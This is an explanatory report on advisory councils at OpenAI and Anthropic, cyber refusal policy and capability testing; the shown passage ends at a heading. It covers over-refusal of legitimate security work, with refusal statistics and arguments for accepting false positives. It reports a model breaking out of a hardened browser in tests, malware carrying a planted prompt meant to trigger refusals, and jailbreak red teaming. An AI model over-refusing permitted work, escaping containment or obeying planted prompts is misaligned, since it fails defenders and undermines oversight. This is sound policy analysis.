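# Advisory councils of practitioners in frontier AI labs and the line between useful capability and misuse

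## What is a practitioner advisory council, and which AI labs have one?

A practitioner advisory council is a standing group of outside specialists who advise an AI company on what its models should do for users and what they should refuse. Its members work in the fields they advise on, for example as security engineers, clinicians, laboratory biologists, or penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and find weaknesses before criminals do. The company is free to reject their advice. The clearest example is OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, which the company announced in December 2025 with cybersecurity as its first subject.

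The companies that set up these councils are frontier labs, which develop AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A lab's staff can measure whether a model finds a flaw in a piece of software, but security practitioners are better placed to judge whether that ability matters more to the people who patch hospital networks or to the people who extort hospitals.

Labs publish little about what these councils do. An announcement is evidence of what a company intended at the time. Records of advice that a lab received and acted on would be much better evidence, but they are rare. Most judgements about a council's influence are therefore inferences from related arrangements, such as outside testing, about which labs have published more.

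### Basic terms

Labs need advice because some knowledge and tools are dual-use, meaning they can be used to protect or to harm. To repair a flaw, an engineer has to understand how someone could exploit it, and an intruder needs the same knowledge. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the post announcing the Council, that defensive and offensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques".

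A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests that would enable clear abuse, and it monitors activity across its products, partly with classifiers, which are separate programs that label a request or an answer as allowed or not allowed. When activity looks unsafe, OpenAI may block the answer, pass the request to a less capable model or refer the case for enforcement. Rules about who may use a capability are also safeguards. All of these measures can produce false positives, which are legitimate requests blocked by mistake. OpenAI conceded in the same post that no system could prevent all misuse in cybersecurity "without severely impacting defensive uses", so someone has to decide how to balance preventing misuse against allowing legitimate work.

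An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. A common format in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag contest, in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI reported scores on these challenges of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, in November. The company announced the Council a few weeks after the second result.

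A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a lab commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. Its cybersecurity thresholds refer to zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model counts as High if it can write working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems, or if it gives meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, vital systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

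OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, also sets different requirements for the two levels. Staff may not deploy a High model until they have sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a Critical model must have safeguards during development too. OpenAI can still release a Critical model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September 2026, the company designated its Astra model as Critical, the first to reach that level, and judged it fit for release behind stronger safeguards. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had described Critical more strictly, as the level at which a model is unsafe to release to the public.

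OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on the company's duties under Californian and European law, describes automated test results as proxies. Some can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. Staff therefore also weigh red teaming by human experts, expert consultations and outside evaluations, and then make what the company calls a "holistic judgment". Outsiders can take part at several points in this process.

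### Five ways in which outsiders take part

The "experts" mentioned in a lab's documents can differ greatly in who picks them, what they get to see and whether they can stop anything.

The company picks the members of a standing advisory council, sets its subject and decides what to show them, which may include an unreleased model. Members cannot stop a release. They are useful for questions that nobody has yet turned into a test, such as which requests a model should answer for a stranger. Councils also exist outside security. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of researchers who advise the company on what healthy use of its products looks like.

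In red teaming, a lab hires or invites a team to attack a system it provides and find weaknesses in the system's protections. OpenAI described the job of its outside red teams as trying to get past all of its defences from end to end, as a determined and well-resourced adversary would. They spend much of their effort looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging requests that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The team reports the weaknesses it finds, and the lab decides which to fix and whether to hold back a release in the meantime.

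In September 2023, OpenAI invited specialists from many fields to apply to its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of testers meant to replace one-off recruitment before each major release. The company selected members for particular projects, paid them for that work and often required confidentiality. Members stayed in the network between projects, as they would on a council, but they tested models when OpenAI asked and had no general role in advising on where the limits should be. OpenAI later gave that role to the Frontier Risk Council.

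A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that assesses a model, usually with its own methods. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete unaided, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, have both done this for OpenAI. OpenAI described its terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). For GPT-5, it gave outside organisations early versions of the model. Those working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested it with and without its safeguards, and several others could read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. OpenAI also reviews their publications and must approve them in writing, and its sample contract treats the outputs of unreleased models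 as confidential. Evaluators cannot block a launch under these terms.

Two other kinds of work in the same post come closer to advice. One is what OpenAI calls subject-matter expert probing, in which specialists try a model on realistic tasks from their own field and fill in structured surveys. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel worked through biological scenarios it had devised, using a version of the model that would answer any request. The panel members then scored how much the model would add to what an expert like themselves, or a novice, could do with the tools they would otherwise have. This added ability is called uplift. OpenAI distinguishes this work from red teaming because it assesses how useful the model is to a person with a goal, rather than how strong a particular safeguard is.

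The other kind is methodology review, in which outsiders examine a lab's tests rather than run their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained copies of it to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the large labs could have repeated that work, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with reviewers and collecting their recommendations. Some of these changed the final procedure. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers can see how it used the advice, which nobody outside the company can do for the Frontier Risk Council.

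In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as the first organisations to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, reported for NPR that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. This gap between promise and practice also matters for judging councils, because a promise of "close collaboration" is vaguer than one of employee-level access and harder to check.

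Trusted access is a scheme in which a lab gives vetted users abilities withheld from the general public, and can revoke their access. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) launched such a scheme as a pilot on 5 February 2026, with an invitation-only tier for security teams that need more capable or more permissive models. Members still may not use the models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems destructively or without authorisation. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participating organisations, which ranged from open-source security teams to large enterprises. By August, OpenAI was also supplying models to security firms for their own products and services, as announced in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

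Partners in such a scheme see how a model behaves in daily work, including which legitimate tasks it refuses. OpenAI wrote that it expected to change its safeguards and the scheme itself based on what it learned from early participants. That gives partners some influence, but no power over a release. They are also customers who want fewer refusals. A defender's complaint about a blocked request may be accurate even if the defender would suffer little of the harm when the same request succeeds for an attacker. The same caution would apply to a council of defenders.

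Unlike an advisory council, a board committee gets its authority from the company's own governance. The board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit has a Safety and Security Committee, which the OpenAI Foundation describes as governing safety and security practices across the organisation. OpenAI stated in September 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until its safety concerns were met. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told reporters a year later that it would largely keep its powers after the company's restructuring, according to Fortune (2025).

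OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group, but its members are the company's own leaders, so it is not an outside council despite its name. The group recommends the safeguards that a model needs. Under the OpenAI framework, the company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board committee oversees the decision. The OpenAI governance document of May 2026 adds that the company "may solicit" the views of outside experts to assist the group, but states no obligation to do so.

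### OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council

OpenAI announced the Council on 10 December 2025, in a post that it had shared first with Axios. It used the post mainly to warn that it expected its models to keep improving at cyberattack and defence, and that it would now plan as though each new model could reach the High threshold. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the decisive change was the models' ability to work for extended periods, which makes brute-force attacks more practical. He added that a defended environment would catch such attacks "pretty easily". How far that reassurance holds depends on how many real networks count as defended, which working defenders would know.

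In a four-sentence passage, OpenAI wrote that it would set up the Council, an advisory group, to bring experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners into close collaboration with its teams. The group would begin with cybersecurity and later expand into other areas of frontier capability, which the company did not name. Members would advise on "the boundary between useful, responsible capability and potential misuse", and what OpenAI learned from them would "directly inform" its evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI said it would share more soon.

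The two most important of these phrases are "boundary" and "directly inform". "Boundary" also appears a few paragraphs earlier in the same post, where OpenAI acknowledges that it is still exploring which abilities it can offer broadly and which it should restrict to vetted users. The Council's question is thus nearly the same as the design question behind trusted access. A defender could help answer it by pointing out, for example, that a certain refusal stops a routine task, or that a certain answer would save an attacker a week. "Directly inform" commits OpenAI to very little, because it sets no deadline and does not oblige the company to respond to the advice or publish it.

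OpenAI left out most of the information needed to judge the council: who selects the members and for how long, whether they are paid, whether they sign confidentiality agreements, whether they can try unreleased models, and what happens when they disagree with the company. In the same post, OpenAI also announced its trusted-access programme, described its outside red teams, and pointed to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which labs compare threat models. A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and which step is hardest for them. Any later change in OpenAI's safeguards could have come from one of these channels or from the company's own staff, rather than from the council.

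The promised details have not surfaced. Searches for the Council by name up to December 2026 lead to the announcement and to press coverage of it, and to no member list, charter or published advice. Several later OpenAI documents would have been natural places to mention it:

- The February 2026 post that opened trusted access for cyber defenders does not name the Council, although the scheme deals with the boundary on which its members were to advise.
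- OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan published in April, credits conversations with cybersecurity and national security experts in federal and state government and in major companies. It does not name the Council either.
- The governance framework of May 2026 has a section on input from external experts. It lists independent evaluators, stress tests of safeguards, expert opinions and commissioned research, with no reference to a standing council.
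- On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It based the conclusion on internal evaluations and "expert assessments", and did not identify the experts.
- The September post that confirmed the Critical rating reports "expert-led assessments" in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Those experts are anonymous too.

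Members of the Council could have been among the unnamed experts in August and September, but nothing published shows that they were. OpenAI does credit outsiders by name in other settings. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, has separate sections on evaluations by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

The public record doesn't show why the Council has left no public trace. It may never have met. It may have met in private, with members whose employers would rather not be named alongside a vendor, or who have reason to avoid becoming targets themselves. OpenAI may also have dropped the idea in favor of trusted access, where hundreds of working defenders can comment on a model as they use it, which might make a small committee seem redundant. The silence seems less routine given that OpenAI named the members of its well-being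 council in the same announcement that launched it two months earlier.

OpenAI announced its trusted access programme alongside the Council, before any member could have advised on it in that role, so it would be a mistake to credit the Council with the access rules that followed. The programme opened eight weeks after the December post.

### Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council

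Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had announced its own council on 27 August 2025 and had published far more about its members. Anthropic (2025) named the first eleven members of the National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council and expected to add others. The eleven include two former US senators, the Republican Roy Blunt and the Democrat Jon Tester; Patrick Shanahan, a former acting secretary of defense; David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA; and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, who each ran the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, under different presidents.

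The council's stated task is to help Anthropic support the US government and allied democracies in keeping a technological lead. Members will help find and develop uses of AI in areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research, deepen partnerships with the public sector, and support industry standards for responsible use in national security. Anthropic accompanied the announcement with a list of its government business, including a $200 million agreement with the Department of Defense and an offer of Claude to all three branches of government for $1. The standards work could touch on misuse, but the rest of the brief is about where Claude can be useful to governments and does not mention advice on what the model should refuse.

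The members are practitioners, as Anthropic calls them, in national security and public policy, but few have spent their careers in hands-on technical defence. Dave Luber, a former director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, is the closest to the people OpenAI had in mind. He spent 38 years in government service working on cyber operations and threats from other states. Hruby, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories with a background in nuclear weapons science, has technical knowledge of another dangerous field. Most of the others know how governments make decisions, purchases and laws, which a company needs to know if it wants to sell to a defence ministry.

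In the same announcement, Anthropic pointed to other partners for technical judgement on dangerous capabilities. Nuclear experts at the Department of Energy had assessed whether its models could reveal sensitive information about nuclear weapons. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute had tested the models' abilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. On this evidence, government evaluators and Anthropic's own staff, rather than the council, were responsible for locating the line between useful capability and misuse.

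One member, Richard Fontaine, has a route to formal power outside the council. He heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board. Anthropic mentioned no comparable role for the other ten members.

OpenAI gave some of the same work to one person in November 2026, when it appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, as its Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization. OpenAI said he would advise on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security, especially with US allies, and explain the operational needs of national security institutions to its own teams. The post's purpose is much closer to that of Anthropic's council than to that of the Frontier Risk Council. Both companies have publicly named advisers on defence contracts, but OpenAI has not named the security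 practitioners who advise it on refusals.

### The bodies compared

The table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI may have comparable bodies. "Not disclosed" means the information is not in the company's announcements.

| Body | Stated task | Members | Access to unreleased models | Publication of advice | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Frontier Risk Council (announced December 2025) | Advise on the boundary between useful capability and misuse, first in cybersecurity | Not disclosed; "cyber defenders and security practitioners" | Not disclosed | None found by December 2026 | None announced; advisory |
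| Anthropic National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council (August 2025) | Find government uses of AI, build partnerships, support standards | Eleven named at launch | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None announced; advisory |
| OpenAI Red Teaming Network (2023) | Test models and products for weaknesses when called on | Specialists chosen from applicants | Yes, on projects that call for it | Limited by confidentiality agreements | None |
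| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee (board committee, for contrast) | Govern safety and security practices across OpenAI | Board members, with Zico Kolter as chair | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Can delay a release, together with the full board |

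## Why is the line between useful capability and misuse hard to draw in cybersecurity?

An engineer who wants to repair a program and an intruder who wants to break into it both start by finding a flaw. Their work diverges only when the engineer writes a patch and the intruder writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a system do something its owner never allowed. Defenders and attackers also share many tools. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a discussion of refusal policy by the AI security company Irregular, mentions two that both groups regularly use: Wireshark, which records network traffic, and Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits.

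Banning all cybersecurity requests would hurt defenders, so labs have to decide which ones to allow, and the right place for the line moves over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which draws on discussions among experts from the member labs, explains that people keep discovering new flaws and patching old ones, so an ability that looks advanced today may become routine defensive practice. Several labs' capability thresholds refer to attacks on "hardened" or fully patched targets, but the Forum found limited agreement on what counts as best practice in security. These thresholds also get harder to reach as defences improve, even if their wording stays the same.

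In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It gave the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

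The line also depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic aimed to stop Claude Fable 5, the publicly available counterpart of its more restricted Mythos 5, from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. Under that rule, Fable 5 can be allowed to find more flaws when a competitor releases a more capable model.

### A ladder of requests

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows how small additions can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one. A user first asks a model to check private code for syntax errors, then for common security flaws, then to write an exploit for any flaw it finds, and finally to search the internet for targets and attack them. Although these steps are easy to tell apart on paper, the people making the requests are much harder to distinguish,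 as a slightly different series of five requests shows.

The least risky request is to explain a flaw that someone has already published. A defender needs to know whether the flaw affects their systems and how quickly to patch it. An attacker mostly gets a faster reading of public material, but that still has some value. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or from the patch itself, and such an exploit works on everyone who has not yet installed the patch. To tell defenders from attackers, a lab would need to know whether the person asking runs the affected software or is looking for people who do. The potential harm is small enough that Anthropic treats questions about historical flaws as benign.

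A request to audit one's own code is hard to judge because a codebase looks the same to a model whether the user wrote it or stole it. Knowing who owns the code barely helps with open-source software, since anyone may read it. The audit produces a list of possible flaws, which a defender can fix and an attacker can try to exploit. The attacker still has to turn one of them into a working attack, so Linder and colleagues class such a scan as only a minimal contribution to an attack.

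Safeguards can still block legitimate users. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a senior product engineer, describes how Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code found a flaw in the engineer's own product that needed a one-line fix, and how a safeguard then stopped the work. Anthropic's published categories for Fable 5 treat fixing a simple flaw as benign. The engineer could have proved control of the product, but the request included no such proof.

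On the third rung, the user asks for a test that proves a flaw exists. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explained why such tests are needed in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. A suspected flaw may be practically unreachable, or it may appear only in a rare configuration. Researchers who cannot reproduce it can hardly confirm that it is dangerous, decide how urgently to fix it or check that the patch works. An attacker with the same test also learns that the flaw is real and which input triggers it. It would help to know whether the user will run the test on their own copy of the software and whether the maker has already issued a patch.

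A working exploit is the fourth rung. Penetration testers and companies' in-house attack teams build exploits to show how far an intruder could get and whether anyone would notice. The same exploit would spare a criminal much of the skilled work. Anthropic blocked exploit development in Fable 5 while acknowledging that it is part of the daily work of security professionals. According to the company, whether the work is legitimate depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

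Both OpenAI and Anthropic have placed an access boundary between the third rung, validating flaws, and the fourth, developing exploits. According to InternetUA, OpenAI's ordinary verified users may assess flaws and check patches but need further approval to develop exploits. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, likewise puts the validation of flaws in its first tier and exploit development in its second. The boundary is blurry in practice because a tester often has to show what an intruder could do with a flaw to establish how serious it is, and a convincing demonstration is already close to an exploit.

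At the highest level of assistance, the user asks the model to run the exploit against someone else's system. A complete ban would block legitimate work by penetration testers, whose clients need to know whether their defences would hold. But the same help would give an attacker nearly the whole intrusion. Legitimacy depends on whether the target's owner has permitted this test on this system, and a lab has to look for that permission in a contract. Anthropic asks in-house attack teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and it requires separate approval for work on customers' systems. It also prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

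A patient attacker may never need to make a high-risk request. Linder and colleagues warn that someone can divide an attack into many requests that each contribute little, and they cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features*, the campaign's suspected state-backed operators used Claude Code to automate attacks on 30 organisations. Attackers can also spread their requests over several accounts. A lab that judges each request separately will therefore miss some attacks, even if it judges each request sensibly.

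### Why users cannot simply explain themselves

A lab could let users state the missing facts about themselves and the target, but an attacker can type the same statement, and the wording of a request already influences models more than it should. Linder and colleagues gave three frontier models two requests for identical actions with different introductions, and all three refused one and carried out the other. They recommend judging the technical content of a request and ignoring the stated purpose. That makes a model harder to persuade, but it also means a defender and an attacker who ask for the same thing get the same answer.

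Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that honest explanations could backfire. They analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. Three models from 2024 refused, deflected or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 43.8% for requests to make systems harder to attack, 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis.

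Prompts that mentioned authorisation, such as by saying the user was on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for the rest. When the researchers removed those statements from the refused prompts and tried again, the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks, which often include false ones. The reported rates imply that only about one prompt in twenty contained such a claim, so the comparison rests on a small group. The models are also far behind current ones, so these refusal rates may not hold today.

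The problem affects older and newer models alike, because a claim that anyone can make proves very little. Labs have to collect better evidence outside the conversation, such as identity documents and business registrations. These are more reliable evidence of who a user is than of what the user will do. The Frontier Model Forum points out that people can forge credentials or change employers, and that legitimate organisations can have malicious insiders.

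### How rare misuse produces many false positives

Even a very accurate classifier blocks mostly legitimate requests if misuse is rare. Suppose users of a hypothetical service make 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones would block 990 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, so only about 2% of its blocks would be correct.

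The share of blocks that are correct is pc / (pc + (1 − p)f), where p is the malicious share of requests, c is the share of malicious requests caught, and f is the false-positive rate. The table shows how this share changes with the false-positive rate and the malicious share of requests when the classifier catches 99% of malicious requests.

| Malicious requests per million | False-positive rate | Malicious requests stopped | Legitimate requests stopped | Correct share of blocks |
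|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 990 | 49,950 | about 2% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | about 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | about 50% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 9,900 | 49,500 | about 17% |

Catching every malicious request instead of 99% of them would barely change the first row, because legitimate requests far outnumber malicious ones. To wrongly block fewer requests, a lab has to reduce the false-positive rate or move known defenders into a trusted access scheme, which leaves fewer legitimate requests for the classifier to misclassify.

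The illustration leaves out two complications. First, some users meet more false positives than others, and the results of Campbell and colleagues indicate that someone who analyses malware all day will meet far more than the average suggests. Second, catching 99% of malicious requests does not mean stopping 99% of attackers, because they can reword a request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Labs therefore also look for accounts that repeatedly probe the limits.

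### What practitioners know that a lab does not

A lab can count how often people ask for something, but it can't tell from its logs how many of them had a good reason. Working defenders can help because they know what is normal in their jobs. Linder and colleagues compare two almost identical requests for a guide to making software start automatically, one when a user logs in to Windows and the other when a Cisco network device boots. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same category, but the experts consulted for the paper rated the Windows request as quite common among legitimate users and the Cisco request as uncommon, riskier and technically harder.

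Such ratings are limited because experts judge how common a task is from the places where they have worked. Linder and colleagues conclude that a lab should probably estimate frequency from collected data. A council of a dozen people could not describe the true mix of requests from memory. Its members could help more by reviewing samples of real requests with the lab's staff, or by bringing records from their own teams. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's threat research group Talos, Bianco (2026) advises security teams to monitor how often models refuse them. Such records would be better evidence than a member's general impression that refusals are a nuisance.

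Practitioners also know how blocked requests can hold up defensive work. The best-documented case comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. Staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

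Bianco adds that the switch delayed the response, and that most organisations could not have made it, since few have Hugging Face's experience of running such models. The harm a refusal does depends heavily on who is refused and when. The engineer with the one-line fix could make the change by hand, but a small hospital's security team in the middle of an attack might have no alternative ready. Refusals are a further problem for automated defences, because a person can rephrase a refused request, whereas an agent may simply fail and leave a system exposed.

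Labs cannot see some of the effects of refusing legitimate security work because the affected users have left. A practitioner at the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media in July 2026 that he still used an older Claude model because newer ones increasingly blocked the analysis of attack code. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reported that vendors were adding models they host themselves. A lab that sees fewer refusals might conclude that its classifier has improved, when the affected defenders have switched to other models. Attackers have noticed these refusals too. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) described malicious code containing a fake weapons request, apparently meant to make AI tools refuse to analyse it.

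The third contribution is knowledge of what holds attackers back. The Frontier Model Forum advises labs to identify bottlenecks, the hardest steps in an attack, and to concentrate safeguards there. Refusing to help with a step that attackers find easy slows defenders and prevents little. Anthropic made a judgement of this kind in its rules for Fable 5. The rules permit much ordinary flaw-finding, on the grounds that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing what to fix, but block automatic exploit writing. For a skilled group that writes its own exploits, however, the bottleneck may be finding an undiscovered flaw, in which case the separate block on the most difficult flaw-finding matters more. People who investigate break-ins have seen where different intruders got stuck, and can tell a lab which of these blocks is likely to slow down which attackers.

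### The case for accepting many false positives

A lab may be right to block many legitimate cybersecurity requests. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the total harm. A permissive model gives many users modest benefits, but the harm from it could come from a single attack.

If a defender loses half an hour to each wrongly blocked request, the 5% false-positive rate in the illustration wastes about 25,000 hours, or around 25 hours for each malicious request stopped. That could be worthwhile if one of those 990 malicious requests would have helped someone shut down a hospital network. The 2% figure isn't enough to judge the tradeoff because it doesn't include how much harm each correct block prevents.

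Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting to frustrate legitimate users, because it believed that misuse could be catastrophic. In cybersecurity, it set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting that more harmless requests would be blocked. A biology student whose question is blocked mostly loses time, but a blocked incident responder may leave an intruder inside a network for longer, so a refusal in cybersecurity can contribute to the harm that the safeguard is meant to prevent. Dozens of security leaders feared a similar effect from government restrictions on Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

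Defenders are poorly placed to judge the tradeoff between useful capability and misuse on their own, since much of the harm from misuse falls on other people. They also rarely learn of attacks that failed because a model refused to help. Hugging Face, which had as much reason to complain as anyone, wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Much of the disagreement is about what attackers can do after a model refuses to help them. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that freely downloadable models such as Kimi K3 rival the American ones, whose lead is at most a few months. Bianco likewise thinks that frontier models have lost most of the advantage that used to justify the friction. Anthropic, however, described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding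 and exploiting flaws. Both positions can be partly right, since the strongest model may still be a few months ahead. Blocking its misuse would then give defenders a few months to find and patch flaws that attackers will soon be able to find themselves, provided the block doesn't also keep defenders from using the model.

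## How do security practitioners shape threat models and capability tests?

Before releasing a model, a lab tries to find out how much the model would help an attacker. Staff list the attackers that worry them, break an attack into stages and look for the stage that holds attackers back. They then write tasks that test the model on this stage, compare it with human experts, choose a score that would be worrying, and interpret the result. Practitioners can catch mistakes at every step. Most documented cases involve a lab's own security staff, outside evaluators or biologists, and only a few involve an advisory council.

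### From attackers to bottlenecks

In the system card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026, OpenAI said the attackers it had in mind included mid-tier nation states, cyberterrorist groups, criminal operations, and small, moderately skilled groups that attack many poorly defended targets at once. The company also chose three outcomes that it would count as catastrophic: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems.

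A practitioner can point out who is missing from such a list. The Frontier Model Forum found that labs' frameworks mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for the most skilled and best-resourced groups. Those groups may gain less from a model, but they could do the most damage with it. Two months later, OpenAI's card for Astra explicitly covered well-resourced attackers, as well as hijacked accounts of trusted users and attacks that the model starts without being asked. OpenAI did not say whether outsiders had suggested any of these additions.

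OpenAI has published more about how outsiders influenced its biological scenarios. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI developed four scenarios involving new biological threats and incorporated feedback from independent experts and the Frontier Risk Council. Showing the material to trusted outsiders also helped it develop six new tasks for testing its safeguards. By September, it had held a two-day workshop for 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders, who helped it define the main bottlenecks and choose evaluations to monitor them.

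The earliest system card to mention the Frontier Risk Council is the one for GPT-5.5, from April 2026. OpenAI credited advisers from what it called the Cyber Frontier Risk Council with helping to identify legitimate defensive work that its safeguards might block. The Council was thus active within five months of its announcement, and by July it was also advising on biology. None of the three system cards credits it with writing a cyber test or setting a cyber threshold.

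Once a lab has its attackers and scenarios, it breaks each attack into stages. Security teams call this sequence a kill chain, and public catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK list the techniques attackers use at each stage. Listing the stages helps a lab notice what its tests leave out. Irregular, for example, tests three skills separately: attacking networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading detection. GPT-5.5 succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at the first two but only 54% at evasion, a weakness that a lab would have missed if it tested only for finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular concluded that the model was still weak in operational security, which includes the ability to avoid being noticed and traced.

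The next step is to find each attacker's bottleneck. OpenAI judged that existing groups lacked the skills, staff time, hardware or money to carry out its three catastrophic scenarios while evading defences. GPT-5.6 had become much better at finding and exploiting flaws over long periods, but OpenAI described the gain as "broad but shallow" and did not think it necessarily removed the bottlenecks in attacks on hardened targets. People who investigate intrusions can check such judgements.

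The model being tested can have a bottleneck too. OpenAI let GPT-5.5 search hardened, widely used software for flaws over several days. The model found promising leads but struggled to decide which to pursue and to turn crashes into controlled attacks. OpenAI counted a crash only as a lead and required evidence that an attacker could do something useful with it. Counting crashes alone would have overestimated the model's ability to develop attacks.

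### Why practitioners doubt capture-the-flag scores

For years, labs have tested models' hacking skill with capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI reported a rise in scores from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 was scoring too high on the company's professional-level challenges for them to measure further progress. OpenAI had retired the test by Astra's release in September.

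OpenAI's test depended on expert judgement even though a computer could grade the answers. It used public challenges in fields such as cryptography, web attacks and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). An in-house cybersecurity expert decided whether each challenge required high-school, college or professional skills, and another expert might have sorted some of them differently. Challenges at the two harder levels required combining at least two steps of exploitation and could not be solved by copying a textbook example.

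Practitioners have several reasons to doubt that these scores measure the ability to carry out a real intrusion. A player knows that the system has a flaw and a flag to find, whereas an intruder may not know whether a network has a usable weakness or where anything valuable is. The Frontier Model Forum adds that published solutions may have been in a model's training data, and that labs give their models different tools, which makes scores hard to compare. The player also usually faces no defender, which matters a great deal if defended environments catch brute-force attacks as easily as OpenAI's Matin told Axios they do.

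Low scores were still useful, because a model that cannot break into a deliberately vulnerable system is unlikely to defeat a well-protected one, and the test is easy to repeat. The test became much less useful once models started passing it.

### Practice networks and real products

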